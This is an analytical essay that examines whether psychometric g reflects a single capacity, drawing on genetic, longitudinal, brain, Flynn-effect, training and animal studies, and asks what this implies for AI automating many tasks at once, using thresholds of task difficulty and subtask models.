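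### Genetic evidence

The genetic correlation between two tests is the extent to which the same DNA differences are associated with higher or lower scores on both. De la Fuente, Davies and colleagues (2021), in *A general dimension of genetic sharing across diverse cognitive traits*, estimated these correlations for seven tests from the UK Biobank, a large health study. The number of people who took each test ranged from 11,263 to 331,679.

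The genetic correlations were all positive and averaged 0.53, compared with 0.23 for correlations between the scores themselves. A single genetic factor accounted for 58 percent of the genetic variance on average, while an ordinary g factor accounted for 26.5 percent of the variance in scores. De la Fuente and colleagues found a similar average genetic correlation, 0.52, among four tests in a separate Scottish sample of 6,950 people.

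Individual tests differed widely from these averages. The genetic factor accounted for 95 percent of the genetic variance in a test where people connect numbers and letters in alternating order as fast as they can, but only 9 percent for reaction time. The low figure for reaction time is evidence against the simplest theory of mental speed, in which all tests depend on how quick the nervous system is. Chance errors in timing can't explain it, because they aren't inherited, but hand speed could, because it also affects how fast people press a button.

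De la Fuente and colleagues also found 30 stretches of DNA associated with the genetic factor, and 24 that affected the tests in a pattern the common factor couldn't explain. Three were in both groups and are probably false discoveries for g. Earlier research had linked one of these three, on chromosome 17, to general ability, but its largest association in this study was with reaction time.

The genetic factor looks less unified when researchers use more tests. *Genomic insights into the shared and distinct genetic architecture of cognitive function* analysed 12 measures from the same Biobank. A single factor scored only 0.71 on a common index of fit, where 1 is perfect and psychologists usually want at least 0.95. Three correlated factors scored 0.96, and the highest correlation between any two was 0.65. A single factor had scored 0.97 in the seven-test study, but that study had only about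 one test for each broad ability, so it couldn't detect broad abilities between g and the individual tests.

A 2025 study, *Multivariate genome-wide analysis reveals shared genetic architecture and brain structural correlates*, combined data on six traits, including memory, executive function, reaction time and years of education (848,919 people for education alone). It doesn't help much with premise 2, because it started by fitting a common factor, and one of the six traits was itself a measure of general intelligence.

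Even a perfect genetic factor would not show whether test scores correlate because of one capacity or many. If g is one capacity, genes that affect it will affect every test. But in Thomson's model, a gene that improves some elements will also affect every test that uses them. In the mutualism example, a gene that raised the first ability's ceiling by 2 points would raise the second ability by 0.66, so a geneticist would find that the gene influenced both. De la Fuente and colleagues say their results are insufficient to determine the cause of the positive manifold.

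### Evidence from people tested twice

If abilities help each other grow, people who start with a larger vocabulary should later gain more in reasoning, and better reasoners should gain more vocabulary. A single growing capacity would raise both scores without either directly affecting the other. Kievit and colleagues tested this with 785 people aged 14 to 24, who defined words and completed visual patterns. About a year and a half later, 566 of them took the tests again.

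Kievit and colleagues compared three models of the changes. The first had a single g that grew over time. The second, based on the psychologist Raymond Cattell's investment theory, allowed reasoning to help vocabulary but not the reverse. The third, the mutualism model, allowed help in both directions and fitted far better than the others. By their statistical criterion, it was about 20 million times more likely to be the best of the three. The effect of initial vocabulary on gains in reasoning was 0.20, and the effect of initial reasoning on gains in vocabulary was 0.14. Both effects are small, accounting for about 4 and 2 percent of the variance in gains.

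There was also little growth to explain. The average reasoning score rose from 29.0 to 29.6 out of 35, and the average vocabulary score from 58.6 to 59.0. Kievit and colleagues acknowledge that the g model was crude because it used only two tests. They think it most likely that a general factor exists and that abilities also strengthen each other.

A more serious problem is that chance errors in test scores can make it look as if abilities help each other grow. *Dangers of including outcome at baseline as a covariate* reanalysed the data because the original study had adjusted each person's gain for the starting score on the same test. Suppose that nobody's ability changes between two sittings. Among people with the same first reasoning score, those with larger vocabularies are more likely to have been unlucky, because vocabulary correlates with reasoning ability, so they will tend to score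 higher the next time. If reasoning scores correlate at 0.8 between sittings and at 0.5 with vocabulary, this alone produces an apparent effect of vocabulary on reasoning gains of 0.21, which is as large as the effect in the study.

Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, repeated the analysis with 227 children aged six to eight, whose abilities were changing much faster, and added a third round of tests. The mutualism model again fit best, and simulations showed that such data could have favoured one of the other models. The replication makes a fluke less likely, but it used the same kind of model, so it doesn't fully answer the objection about chance errors.

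Griffiths, Kievit and Norbury (2022) note in *Mutualistic coupling of vocabulary and non‐verbal reasoning in children* that children with language disorders also tend to have below-average non-verbal ability. Mutualism would explain this, since poor language would slow the growth of other skills, but a single capacity that was weak from the start would explain it too. The clearest way to tell these explanations apart is to improve one ability deliberately and see whether others improve too, as studies of training and schooling try to do.

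### Evidence from the brain

Brain damage that impairs some abilities and spares others counts most heavily against Thomson's theory. Willerman and Bailey (1987), in *A note on Thomson's sampling theory for correlations among mental tests*, judged the theory probably wrong because the evidence pointed to abilities that were anatomically or functionally independent. If abilities don't share parts of the brain, shared parts can't explain their correlation. The single-cause view fits the evidence better, because an injury could destroy one of Spearman's engines and leave the energy supply intact. Mutualism also fits, since abilities that helped each other in childhood can be separate in adults.

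Brain scans give less support to the idea that g has a single cause. In *Intelligence and the brain*, Kievit (2012) compared several models of how measurements of brain regions might relate to g. In one, scans and IQ tests measure the same underlying property, as two thermometers measure one temperature. In another, g depends on several brain properties that need not be closely related. The second model fitted the data better. If it is right, two people could reach the same level of g with different brains, one through more tissue in some region and the other through better connections between regions. De la Fuente and colleagues also estimated the genetic correlation between g and total brain volume at 0.20, which is far too low for brain size to be the single cause.

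None of the theories explains everything on its own. Van der Maas and colleagues think a full account may need overlapping processes, processes that strengthen one another, and some processes that matter much more than others. Premise 2 is therefore justified only in a weak form, that some influences are broad enough to affect most mental tests. Nobody has shown that these influences amount to one capacity. That stronger form of the premise is why it is tempting to look for a single counterpart in machines.

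### What each explanation predicts for machines

Krakauer applies the dispute between Spearman and Thomson to language models. If the models' scores on different tests correlate because of a shared mechanism, such as the design of the network or the task of predicting text, that would resemble a single cause. If the scores correlate because of shared training data, or because newer models are better at everything, there is less reason to infer a single capacity.

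If the correlation had a single cause, some measurable property of an AI system would predict its performance on nearly every task, including tasks nobody had trained it for. Increasing that property would improve performance on all these tasks, and damaging it would reduce performance on all of them. But the tasks could require very different amounts of the property, so performance could rise on all of them together and still reach a useful level on some before others.

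In a machine version of Thomson's model, the elements would be the many facts, patterns and procedures that a system acquires in training. Scores on two benchmarks would correlate because the benchmarks draw on some of the same elements, much as Davidson suggests that different jobs may share steps. The system would be able to do more tasks as training supplied more elements, but it would still be unable to do a task that depended on elements missing from the training data, however high its average score. The network theory implies something similar, except that a system would learn new items faster when it could connect them to related ones it already had.

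Mutualism predicts that training in one skill speeds up learning in others, and that correlations between skills grow as training proceeds. It also implies that if skills already help each other strongly, slightly strengthening the links between them could have a very large effect. In the simulation with 16 abilities, each link had a strength of 0.05, and the abilities settled at about four times the level each would have reached alone. At 0.06 they would settle at ten times that level, and at one fifteenth (about 0.067) they would grow without limit. Van der Maas and colleagues regard unlimited growth as unrealistic for people, and nobody has measured the corresponding strengths in machines.

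Process overlap theory comes closest to supporting premise 5. Suppose an AI system has a 90 percent chance of handling the specialised part of each of many tasks, but only a 20 percent chance of keeping track of its goals to the end. It completes 18 percent of its attempts. If a new method raises its chance of keeping track of its goals to 90 percent, it completes 81 percent, and the improvement appears in all those tasks at once. On tasks where its chance of handling the specialised part is only 20 percent, the same method raises success from 4 percent to 18 percent.

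## Differences between people and the generality of a single mind

Psychometric g describes how people differ from one another. If everyone had some capacity to the same degree, it would contribute nothing to g, however much each person relied on it. According to premise 3, though, the capacity behind g is what lets one human mind handle many kinds of task.

### Two imagined populations

Imagine a population in which every mind contains the same general reasoning mechanism and uses it for everything. A person's score on task i is

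score = R + sᵢ

where R is the strength of the mechanism and sᵢ is a skill specific to that task, which averages zero across the population. If the specific skills are independent and equally variable, the correlation between any two tasks is

correlation = variance of R / (variance of R + variance of s)

Everyone here has an R of 100, so R has zero variance and the correlations between task scores are all zero. A psychologist who tested these people would find no g. Yet an injury that cut one person's R to 50 would lower that person's score on every task by 50 points.

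A population could show a general factor in its test scores even if its members' minds had no general mechanism. Suppose each mind is a set of 20 separate modules, such as one for recognising faces, one for counting and one for finding the way home. The modules share no parts, but childhood nutrition and health affect all of them. If health correlates at 0.7 with the quality of each module, scores on any two tasks correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. A single factor then accounts for 49 percent of the variance, about as much as g does on human tests. That factor is health, and nobody in this population could learn a kind of task that none of the 20 modules handles.

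Minds can therefore be general in a population without g, and g can appear in a population of narrow minds. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006), who writes on the risks of AI, gives an evolutionary reason to think that humans, like the first population, have general minds. A complex organ needs many genes working together. If it needed ten, and each was present in only half the population, only one person in 1,024 would have all ten. Natural selection can therefore build complex organs only from genes that nearly everyone has. One robin may have smoother feathers than another, but they both have wings. So if general thought depends on a complex mechanism, nearly every human has it.

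The argument applies to the parts of the mechanism but much less to its size or speed. All robins have wings, but some have longer wings than others, and people might likewise differ in the power of a mechanism they all share. If so, g would partly reflect the mechanism after all, though the correlations alone couldn't show that it does.

For AI, the property of interest belongs to a single system. Serpico and Frixione (2018), in *Can the g Factor Play a Role in Artificial General Intelligence Research?*, write that research on artificial general intelligence conceives of intelligence as flexible, general-purpose and able to adapt to different contexts and tasks. A high IQ score is weak evidence that a machine has this property. A person's score is informative because a century of testing has established what else people with high scores tend to do well, but the same abilities may not go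 together in a machine. Chilson and Schwitzgebel draw a similar conclusion, and add that an AI system's failure at some obvious task doesn't show that it lacks outstanding general intelligence either.

### The contrast between humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky uses "general intelligence" for the human capacity to handle a wide range of tasks that other species can't begin to understand, and he warns against confusing it with g. He compares the differences between people that g summarises to "millimeter height differences among a species of giants". He argues that people who equate intelligence with IQ picture someone good at chess and mathematics. They forget that persuasion, social skill and long-term planning also depend on the brain, and that chimpanzees become neither professors nor chief executives.

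*General intelligence* is an article on Arbital, an explanatory website for which Yudkowsky wrote most of the material on AI. Like Yudkowsky's companion piece in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), it starts from the contrast between humans and chimpanzees. It makes the same case with birds. Someone trying to build the first flying machine should ask how birds stay in the air. Looking for a "Fly-Q factor" that predicts which pigeons fly faster or turn more tightly would be much less useful. The analogy is good, but it slightly understates the value of studying differences. If pigeons with larger wings could carry more weight, that would be a clue to how wings work, and the correlates of g may offer similar clues about thinking.

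The article grants that g is some evidence for general intelligence, since IQ probably wouldn't exist if general intelligence didn't. The population of separate modules shows that this inference is weak. The article puts far more weight on the comparison between species. Humans can land probes on Mars and prove Fermat's Last Theorem, although evolution prepared them for neither task, and chimpanzees can do neither. The article infers that the two tasks must share underlying problems.

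Such common problems can be hard to see. An ancient Greek would have thought that captaining a ship and forging metal had little in common. Someone who knows about the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps to correct movements as they happen, can see that both jobs use it. The article predicts that further discoveries about the brain will reveal more of these connections, and concludes that people should already assume more overlap between tasks than they can see. But discoveries can also reveal specialisation. The article mentions that programs came to play Go at a superhuman level without general intelligence, contrary to some serious predictions. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a post on LessWrong, drew a broader lesson from self-driving cars and from programs that played chess and the quiz show Jeopardy!, all of which worked but could do little else. General-purpose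 language models have since made that lesson less persuasive, but the older systems still show that a narrow machine can do some of the tasks that people do with a general mind.

A more basic weakness is that only one species has landed anything on Mars or proved a theorem, and humans differ from chimpanzees in many ways, any of which might be responsible. In September 2022, seanrson raised this problem on the Effective Altruism Forum, in a discussion started by a_e_r, *What Do AI Safety Pitches Not Get About Your Field?* There, seanrson argued that humans gained their knowledge and power through slow, cumulative cultural change rather than through rapid changes to individual brains. A person raised without books, teachers or inherited tools could not land anything on Mars either.

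The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller replied that culture shouldn't get too much credit. Human brains are about three times as heavy as those of chimpanzees, and since the two lineages separated about 6 million years ago, humans have evolved language, teaching, art, music and humour, among other things. Seanrson agreed that these adaptations mattered, but thought they worked by making cumulative culture possible.

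Miller also objected to the term "general intelligence". In a comment of 21 September 2022, he distinguished two uses of "intelligence" in psychology, one for cognitive abilities that all humans share and the other for differences between people in cognitive ability. He placed general intelligence, or g, in the second category and called treating it as a distinctive mental faculty "a serious misunderstanding of the last 120 years of intelligence research". On 4 October he added that this confusion leads people to imagine a superintelligence as a person with an IQ of 900, "whatever that would mean".

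Miller and Yudkowsky both deny that g is what makes the human mind versatile, so much of this disagreement is about words. They differ on whether anything deserves to be called a central capability. Miller's list of adaptations suggests that versatility comes from many evolved abilities working together, whereas *General intelligence* describes factors that add up to one central capability. These factors might include new algorithms, improvements to old ones and larger brains, but the article does not specify how many there are.

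An experiment with young children supports the cultural explanation. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. On physical problems, such as tracking hidden objects and comparing quantities, the children and chimpanzees succeeded on about 68 percent of trials. On social problems, such as copying a solution or understanding a gesture, the children succeeded on about 74 percent and the apes on roughly 35 percent. If the human advantage were a single capacity for reasoning, it should have appeared on both kinds of problem. That capacity might develop later, since toddlers are far from adult ability, but by then it would have years of language and teaching to build on.

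Even if people get most of their knowledge from culture, absorbing it takes an unusual ability to learn. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, advises judging a mind's generality by how much it can learn rather than how much it knows. It treats generality as a matter of degree, not as something a system either has or lacks. The chess computer Deep Blue couldn't play draughts. A variant of the algorithm behind the Go program AlphaGo learned to play chess and Atari games as well, but it couldn't have fetched milk from a shop.

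### Rising scores across generations

If a single capacity lets people do many things, strengthening it should improve performance on many of them at once. The largest natural experiment testing this is the Flynn effect, the rise in IQ scores across generations. *One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) combined 271 samples containing almost 4 million people from 31 countries. It estimated gains per decade of 2.8 IQ points on full test batteries, 4.1 points for fluid reasoning, and 2.1 points for acquired knowledge.

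In the one-factor model, a rise in g should raise each test's average in proportion to its loading. If g rose by half a standard deviation, the four tests with loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 would rise by 0.40, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.25 standard deviations. Gains of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 could not come from g alone, because the later generation would have found the fourth test easier than its performance on the other three could explain.

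Psychologists check for this by testing measurement invariance. A test is invariant across generations if people with the same underlying abilities get the same scores on average, whenever they were born. In *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?* (2004), Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues examined five data sets. Three were Dutch: a Wechsler adult test from 1967 and 1999, an aptitude test from 1984 and 1994–95, and a children's test from 1982 and 1993. The others came from Estonia and Denmark. Measurement invariance did not hold. Increases in the underlying abilities could not explain the gains on some tests, so they concluded that the Flynn effect is not simply a rise in those abilities.

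Te Nijenhuis and van der Flier's *Is the Flynn effect on g?* (2013) reports a compatible result. Across many studies, the size of a test's gain correlated at −0.38 with its g loading, so scores tended to rise less on the tests that best reflect g. Familiarity with timed tests, a greater willingness to guess and more practice with abstract diagrams could all produce this pattern. The result shows that average performance can improve a great deal without a matching improvement in g, though general ability may still have risen somewhat, hidden beneath larger changes in particular skills.

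### Schooling and mental training

The Flynn effect is a difference between people born at different times, but schooling clearly raises the same person's test scores. *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people and found gains of about one to five IQ points for each extra year of education. Many of the studies used changes in the school-leaving age or cut-off dates for starting school, which makes it less likely that the gains appeared because brighter pupils chose to stay longer.

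An IQ gain could be a gain in g or a collection of gains in particular skills. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015) tried to separate these possibilities in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability, or in Specific Skills?* They studied 1,091 Scots who had taken an intelligence test at 11 and took ten more tests at about 70. After allowing for the childhood score, they compared three models of how education affected the later tests. In the model that fitted best, education affected particular tests directly and left g unchanged. In the other two, it affected the tests only by raising g, or affected both g and particular tests.

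Because the study was observational, people with more schooling may have differed in ways that a single test at age 11 missed. Abler children stay in education longer, and one test measures their ability imperfectly, so this problem would probably make schooling appear to raise g. The study did not find that schooling raised g, and this result is more credible because the bias probably runs in the opposite direction.

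Training studies give the experimenter more control. Psychologists distinguish near transfer, where practice on one task improves performance on similar tasks, from far transfer, where it improves performance on very different ones. If someone practises remembering sequences of letters, getting better at remembering sequences of numbers would be near transfer, and getting better at solving unfamiliar pattern puzzles would be far transfer. If working memory training strengthened a general capacity, far transfer should be common.

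Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet have collected much of the evidence against it. In *Do the Benefits of Chess Instruction Transfer to Academic and Cognitive Skills?* (2016), they combined 24 studies and found that children who took chess lessons improved by about a third of a standard deviation more than other children. But hardly any of these studies gave the comparison group a new activity of its own, so the benefit may have come from extra attention or excitement. Sala, Aksayli and colleagues then combined earlier meta-analyses in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (2019). Their largest model pooled 233 results on far transfer from working memory training, video games, music, chess and games that involve exercise. Working memory training improved performance on other memory tasks. After correction for placebo effects and publication bias, the average far transfer across all the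 programmes was zero, with no sign of an exception for any programme or age group.

Some researchers are more hopeful. *Improving Fluid Intelligence With Training on Working Memory* (Au, Sheehan and colleagues, 2015) combined 20 studies of a task in which people must notice when an item matches one from several steps earlier, and estimated a gain in fluid reasoning equivalent to three or four IQ points. Researchers disagree partly about which comparison groups to trust, but even this favourable estimate is small, and it is for reasoning tests, which resemble memory exercises much more than most paid work does.

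These results don't refute premise 3. In the first imagined population, every lesson could teach only a specific skill because everyone's reasoning mechanism was already fixed. A child who learns French, algebra and swimming shows remarkable generality, even if the French lessons do nothing for the swimming. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?* illustrates the difference between narrow and flexible learning with two newcomers to a town. One memorises the route to each shop she needs, and the other studies a map and can then find her way anywhere. Training studies suggest that what people learn from an exercise is usually closer to the memorised routes, but they don't show what enables a person to learn from maps in the first place.

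The evidence is a bigger problem for the step from premise 3 to premise 4, which requires a general capacity that grows with training. The human studies show much more clearly that training improves particular skills than that it improves any such capacity. The parallel is loose, because training an AI model builds its abilities from scratch, which a few weeks of exercises cannot do for an adult. But human training offers little support for the claim that a machine's general capacity grows with training, so that claim needs evidence from machines.

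### One person on a hundred days

A correlation across people need not hold within any of them. Fast typists tend to make fewer mistakes than slow typists because practice improves both speed and accuracy, but almost anyone who types faster than usual makes more mistakes. Testing many typists once each would therefore show a positive correlation between speed and accuracy, while testing a single typist every day might show a negative one.

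Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020) made this comparison for mental abilities in *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures of cognitive abilities*. They had 101 young adults perform nine tasks on about 100 days over six months. The tasks covered working memory, memory for events and speed of perception, each with verbal, numerical and spatial material. The data allowed the usual factor analysis across people and a separate one for each person across days.

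The general factor was much weaker within people than between them. Working memory accounted for the largest share of what the tasks had in common both within and between people, but the within-person patterns varied considerably from one person to the next. A correlation between two abilities across the population therefore gave little indication of whether they would rise and fall together in a particular person.

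Daily fluctuations have their own causes, such as sleep, mood and effort, and are small compared with the growth of ability over a childhood. A stable general mechanism might barely vary from day to day, in which case this method would hardly detect it, just as comparisons between people did not detect it in the first imagined population. The study is useful here mainly because it shows that the structure of a single mind must be measured separately from differences between people.

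### g in other animals

Animal studies can test whether g requires anything specifically human. Matzel, Han and colleagues (2003), in *Individual Differences in the Expression of a "General" Learning Ability in Mice*, gave 56 mice five learning tasks chosen to require different senses, movements and motives. The tasks included navigating, avoiding an unpleasant stimulus and telling objects or smells apart. Mice that learned one task quickly tended to learn the others quickly, and a single factor accounted for 38 percent of the variance.

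This is close to the figure for some human test batteries, yet mice are far less versatile than humans. So the size of g within a species doesn't measure how many things its members can do. If a g factor in a population were enough to make premise 3 true, premise 3 would apply to mice too.

A factor can also describe differences between species. In *The Evolution of Primate General and Cultural Intelligence*, Reader, Hager and Laland (2011) counted published reports of five kinds of behaviour in 62 primate species: innovation, social learning, tool use, deception and extracting hidden food. After they adjusted for how much each species had been studied and for other variables, species with more reports of one behaviour tended to have more of the others. A score combining the five was also related to brain volume and to performance on laboratory learning tasks.

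This is closer than human g to the contrast Yudkowsky has in mind, and it suggests that primate abilities did not evolve completely independently. But species with larger brains may have more capacity in each of many specialised systems. Brain size would then have the same role as health in the second imagined population.

Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2016), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, review both kinds of evidence. They find the studies of rodents and primates consistent with general intelligence, but caution that a statistical factor needs further validation before anyone interprets it as general intelligence. They favour a cultural account of its evolution, in which young animals learn many of their skills from others and this social learning makes a more general intelligence worth having. They also point out that practice can make a learned skill fast and automatic.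 An adult animal's specialised abilities may therefore come from general learning, so they don't show that its mind was modular from the start.

One of the many critical commentaries published with the review, *Domains of generality* (2017), objects that the review describes general intelligence in several ways that are not equivalent, and that the case for the cultural explanation depends on which one a reader adopts. Later evidence also weakened the case for a strong factor within species. In *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?* (2020), Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues collected 555 correlations between animals' performances on different tasks and found an average of only 0.185, so performance on one task typically accounted for about 3 percent of the variance in another. Animal tests are often unreliable, which lowers the correlations, but a strong g is clearly not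 the rule.

### Measuring the generality of one system

A measure of generality that suits premise 3 would apply to a single mind without comparing it to a population. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) propose one in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*. No mind with limited resources can succeed at everything, so they count a system as general if it succeeds at nearly all tasks up to some level of difficulty, even if it fails at harder ones. A specialist, by contrast, succeeds at some very hard tasks but fails at some easy ones.

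The method starts by plotting the system's success rate, ψ(h), against difficulty, h. The area under this curve is the system's capability:

capability = ∫ ψ(h) dh

The next quantity, called the spread, describes how gradually success gives way to failure:

spread = √(2 ∫ h ψ(h) dh − capability²)

Generality is 1 divided by the spread. The formulas are easier to follow if each kind of task has a breaking point, a difficulty above which the system always fails. Capability is then the average breaking point, and the spread is the standard deviation of the breaking points. These three invented systems show how the two measures can differ:

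| System | Breaking points | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong generalist | 4 for half the kinds of task, 6 for the rest | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Specialist | 0 for half, 10 for the rest | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Weak generalist | 1 for half, 3 for the rest | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The first two systems are equally capable, but the specialist can't do even the easiest version of half its tasks. The weak generalist resembles a possibility that *General intelligence* raises, a mind that works across a very wide range of problems but is less able than a human. When Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied their measures to people, other animals and AI systems, they found that some very specialised individuals were highly capable, so high capability does not require generality.

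The results depend on the choice of tasks and on the scale of difficulty. A chess program could score very high on generality if the tasks were all chess problems. And if difficulty meant the proportion of people who fail at a task, an AI system that struggled with different tasks than people do would look less general than a person, even if its failures followed a regular order of their own. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues acknowledge how much depends on the difficulty scale. Still, having to state the scale is an advantage over an analysis of correlations, which never requires one.

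Even a perfect score for generality would not establish a threshold. If the tasks people are paid for ranged evenly from easy to hard, with no plateau in Moravec's landscape, a perfectly general system would still take them over gradually as its capability grew.

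## What would make many tasks become doable at once

Premise 5 requires that a small increase in general ability make most of the remaining tasks doable. This can happen only if those tasks are all just slightly too hard for the system now. A strong general factor doesn't imply that they are, and they can be even if there is no general factor.

### One ability and many levels of difficulty

The analogy with g is strongest if a single ability governs every task. Suppose a system's score on a task is its ability minus the task's difficulty, and it can do the task if the score is above zero. Subtracting a constant doesn't change a correlation, so across any group of systems that differ in ability, scores on every pair of tasks correlate at 1. One factor then accounts for all the variance in scores, compared with 40 to 50 percent on human tests.

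Now suppose that the difficulties follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a standard deviation of σ. A system can do 20 percent of the tasks when its ability is 0.84σ below the average difficulty, and 99 percent when its ability is 2.33σ above it. (No finite ability covers 100 percent, because a bell curve has no upper end.) Going from 20 to 99 percent therefore takes 3.17σ of extra ability. If each tenfold increase in effective compute adds one unit of ability, the gap in orders of magnitude is also 3.17σ:

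| Spread of difficulty (σ) | Gap in orders of magnitude | Increase in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | about 40 times |
| 1 | 3.2 | about 1,500 times |
| 1.26 | 4.0 | 10,000 times |
| 2 | 6.3 | about 2 million times |

These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured σ for paid work. Every row assumes that one ability governs all the tasks, yet the gap ranges from narrow to very wide. Davidson's best guess of 4 orders of magnitude corresponds to a σ of 1.26. If a tenfold increase in compute added two units of ability instead of one, every gap would be half as large. The gap depends on how widely task difficulties vary and how fast ability grows with compute, and a general factor doesn't measure either of these.

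Even a real threshold doesn't guarantee a narrow gap. Suppose a fifth of all tasks have difficulties of 3 or less, and the rest have difficulties between 8 and 8.5. AI could do only 20 percent of tasks as its ability rose from 3 to 8, but it could do all of them once its ability reached 8.5. The gap between doing 20 percent of tasks and doing all of them would still be 5.5 orders of magnitude, because AI would have reached 20 percent at an ability of 3.

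How widely difficulties vary depends on what makes tasks hard for AI. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* lists several possible causes. Some tasks have far more training data than others, some have answers that are easy to check, and driving demands much more reliability than drafting an email. The report also compares two neural networks of similar size. GPT-1, an early language model, took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, while AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, took 2 × 10²³, about 4 orders of magnitude more. This gap is only a rough guide to the difficulty of the tasks, because part of it reflects how AlphaStar learned, by playing against a league of other versions of itself.

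The range within a single task can be smaller. Davidson estimates that a Go program needs 4 to 9 doublings of training compute, or 1 to 3 orders of magnitude, to get from intermediate amateur to the best in the world. Generalising from Go alone would understate the gap for paid work, which includes many tasks that differ from one another much more than a good game of Go differs from a mediocre one.

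A general capacity could narrow the gap by making tasks more alike in difficulty. If an AI system could learn any job from a manual and a few weeks of practice, a shortage of training data would matter much less, and σ would shrink. This is the most promising argument for premise 5, but it requires that the system learn new tasks efficiently. Correlated scores are poor evidence of that ability, because systems trained on every task in advance could equally produce them.

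### Jobs made of many subtasks

The gap can also be narrow when no single capacity exists. In a footnote, Davidson imagines that every job needs 90 subtasks from the same pool of 100, and that AI masters the subtasks one at a time in random order. After mastering 99, AI can complete a job only if the missing subtask is one of the 10 that the job doesn't need, which is true of 10 percent of jobs. After 98, the share is 10/100 × 9/99, or 0.9 percent. Mastering the last subtask therefore raises the share of jobs AI can complete from 10 percent to 100 percent.

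Jobs that need fewer subtasks become doable more gradually. If each job needs only 10, the share that AI can complete after k steps is

k/100 × (k − 1)/99 × … × (k − 9)/91

| Subtasks mastered | Jobs complete if each needs 90 | Jobs complete if each needs 10 | Jobs complete if each needs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | 0.06% | 50% |
| 86 | 0% | 20% | 86% |
| 95 | 0.0003% | 58% | 95% |
| 99 | 10% | 90% | 99% |
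| 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With 10 subtasks per job, someone who counted only completed jobs would see almost no progress in the first 50 steps. Four-fifths of all jobs would become doable in the last 14 steps, even though mastering one subtask never makes another easier.

The subtasks resemble the independent elements in Thomson's sampling model, where two tests correlate because they use some of the same elements. Suppose AI systems' skills at the subtasks vary independently, and a system's score on a job is the sum of its skills at the subtasks it uses. By Thomson's formula, two jobs that each use 90 of the 100 subtasks correlate at √(0.9 × 0.9), or 0.9, and two jobs that each use 10 correlate at 0.1. With 10 subtasks per job, a general factor would account for only 10 percent of the variance in scores, but most jobs would still become doable late and at nearly the same time.

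Many tasks can become doable at once because an AI that can't do one necessary subtask can't complete the job, however good it is at the others. On a test, it could still score well despite failing some of the questions.

AI probably masters easier subtasks first, rather than in the random order assumed for convenience, so the last few subtasks may take much more compute than the early ones. If each job needs 10 subtasks and each of the last 14 subtasks takes half an order of magnitude more compute than the one before, going from a fifth of jobs to all of them takes 7 orders of magnitude more compute. With 90 subtasks per job there would still be almost no gap, because AI could not do even the first fifth of jobs until it had mastered the hardest subtask.

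The order matters even more if some jobs consist entirely of easy subtasks. Imagine ten equally paid jobs, of which the first consists of the 10 easiest subtasks, the second of the next 10, and so on. If AI masters subtasks from easiest to hardest, it can do two jobs after mastering 20 subtasks and one more job after every 10 more. If it masters them in random order, it must master about 86 subtasks, on average, before it can do two jobs. Real jobs probably lie between these cases. Most involve some difficult judgement, but data entry involves less of it than running a hospital.

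People can also do the subtasks that AI can't. If firms could divide every job freely and paid the same for each subtask, AI would be doing 20 percent of the work after 20 steps. Davidson instead assumes that a firm can split a job only once AI has mastered 80 of its 90 subtasks. About 12 percent of jobs reach that point after 87 steps, 34 percent after 88, and all of them after 90. AI therefore reaches 20 percent of the work at about step 88, with 12 steps left. If firms couldn't split jobs at all, it would reach 20 percent only when it mastered the last subtask.

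Davidson illustrates the difficulty with an AI system that can write a presentation from a plan, but only if someone first puts the plan into a suitable format. On a scale of 1 to 5, he gave such practical barriers a weight of 4, the same weight he gave to the differences between domains that suggested a gap of 5 orders of magnitude. He noted that firms would have more time to rearrange their work if AI took decades to cross the gap, though he expected AI to cross even a large gap in less than 20 years.

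With such barriers, AI would master most subtasks before it had much effect on the economy. Tests of individual subtasks would then give more warning of full automation than economic statistics would.

### General intelligence as all or nothing

In Davidson's model, a sudden change comes at the end of many small steps. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, the 2023 essay that treats general intelligence as a binary property, attributes the change to one step. On this view, a generally intelligent system can form a concept of anything, however unfamiliar, and immediately use it to plan. In the comments, its author gives the example of someone who has forgotten noughts and crosses and has an hour to study the rules. This person would work out that the centre square is valuable before playing any practice games, whereas a narrower mind would have to discover it by trial and error.

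Besides Turing-completeness, the essay draws an analogy to probability theory, where a few simple requirements leave only one consistent way to reason under uncertainty. There may likewise be only one way to be generally intelligent, in which case a system either has the necessary algorithm or doesn't. This is a weak argument by itself, because many useful abilities can be achieved in more than one way.

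The essay describes the language models of its time as large trees of problem-solving modules with blanks to fill in. A model answers 2 when it is told that a nonsense word equals −1 and asked to add 3, because it has an arithmetic module with a blank for the variable's name. The tree also has higher-level modules for solving equations and for mathematical reasoning in general. The essay argues that such a model can adapt only in ways its training prepared it for, whereas a generally intelligent system could write new modules for itself.

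The transition would resemble grokking, in which training gradually builds machinery inside a neural network and performance improves sharply once the machinery is complete. The essay adds that language models already used far more compute than the minimum general intelligence might require. The first system to acquire the missing algorithm might therefore surpass humans within a few steps of a single training run. This would make premise 5 true, since many tasks would depend on the same missing component.

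One commenter replied that such a threshold may exist but be so low that machines crossed it long ago. General-purpose computers have been Turing-complete for decades, and progress since then has come from more memory and better programs. Even when a machine can run any program, a person or a training process still has to find the useful ones.

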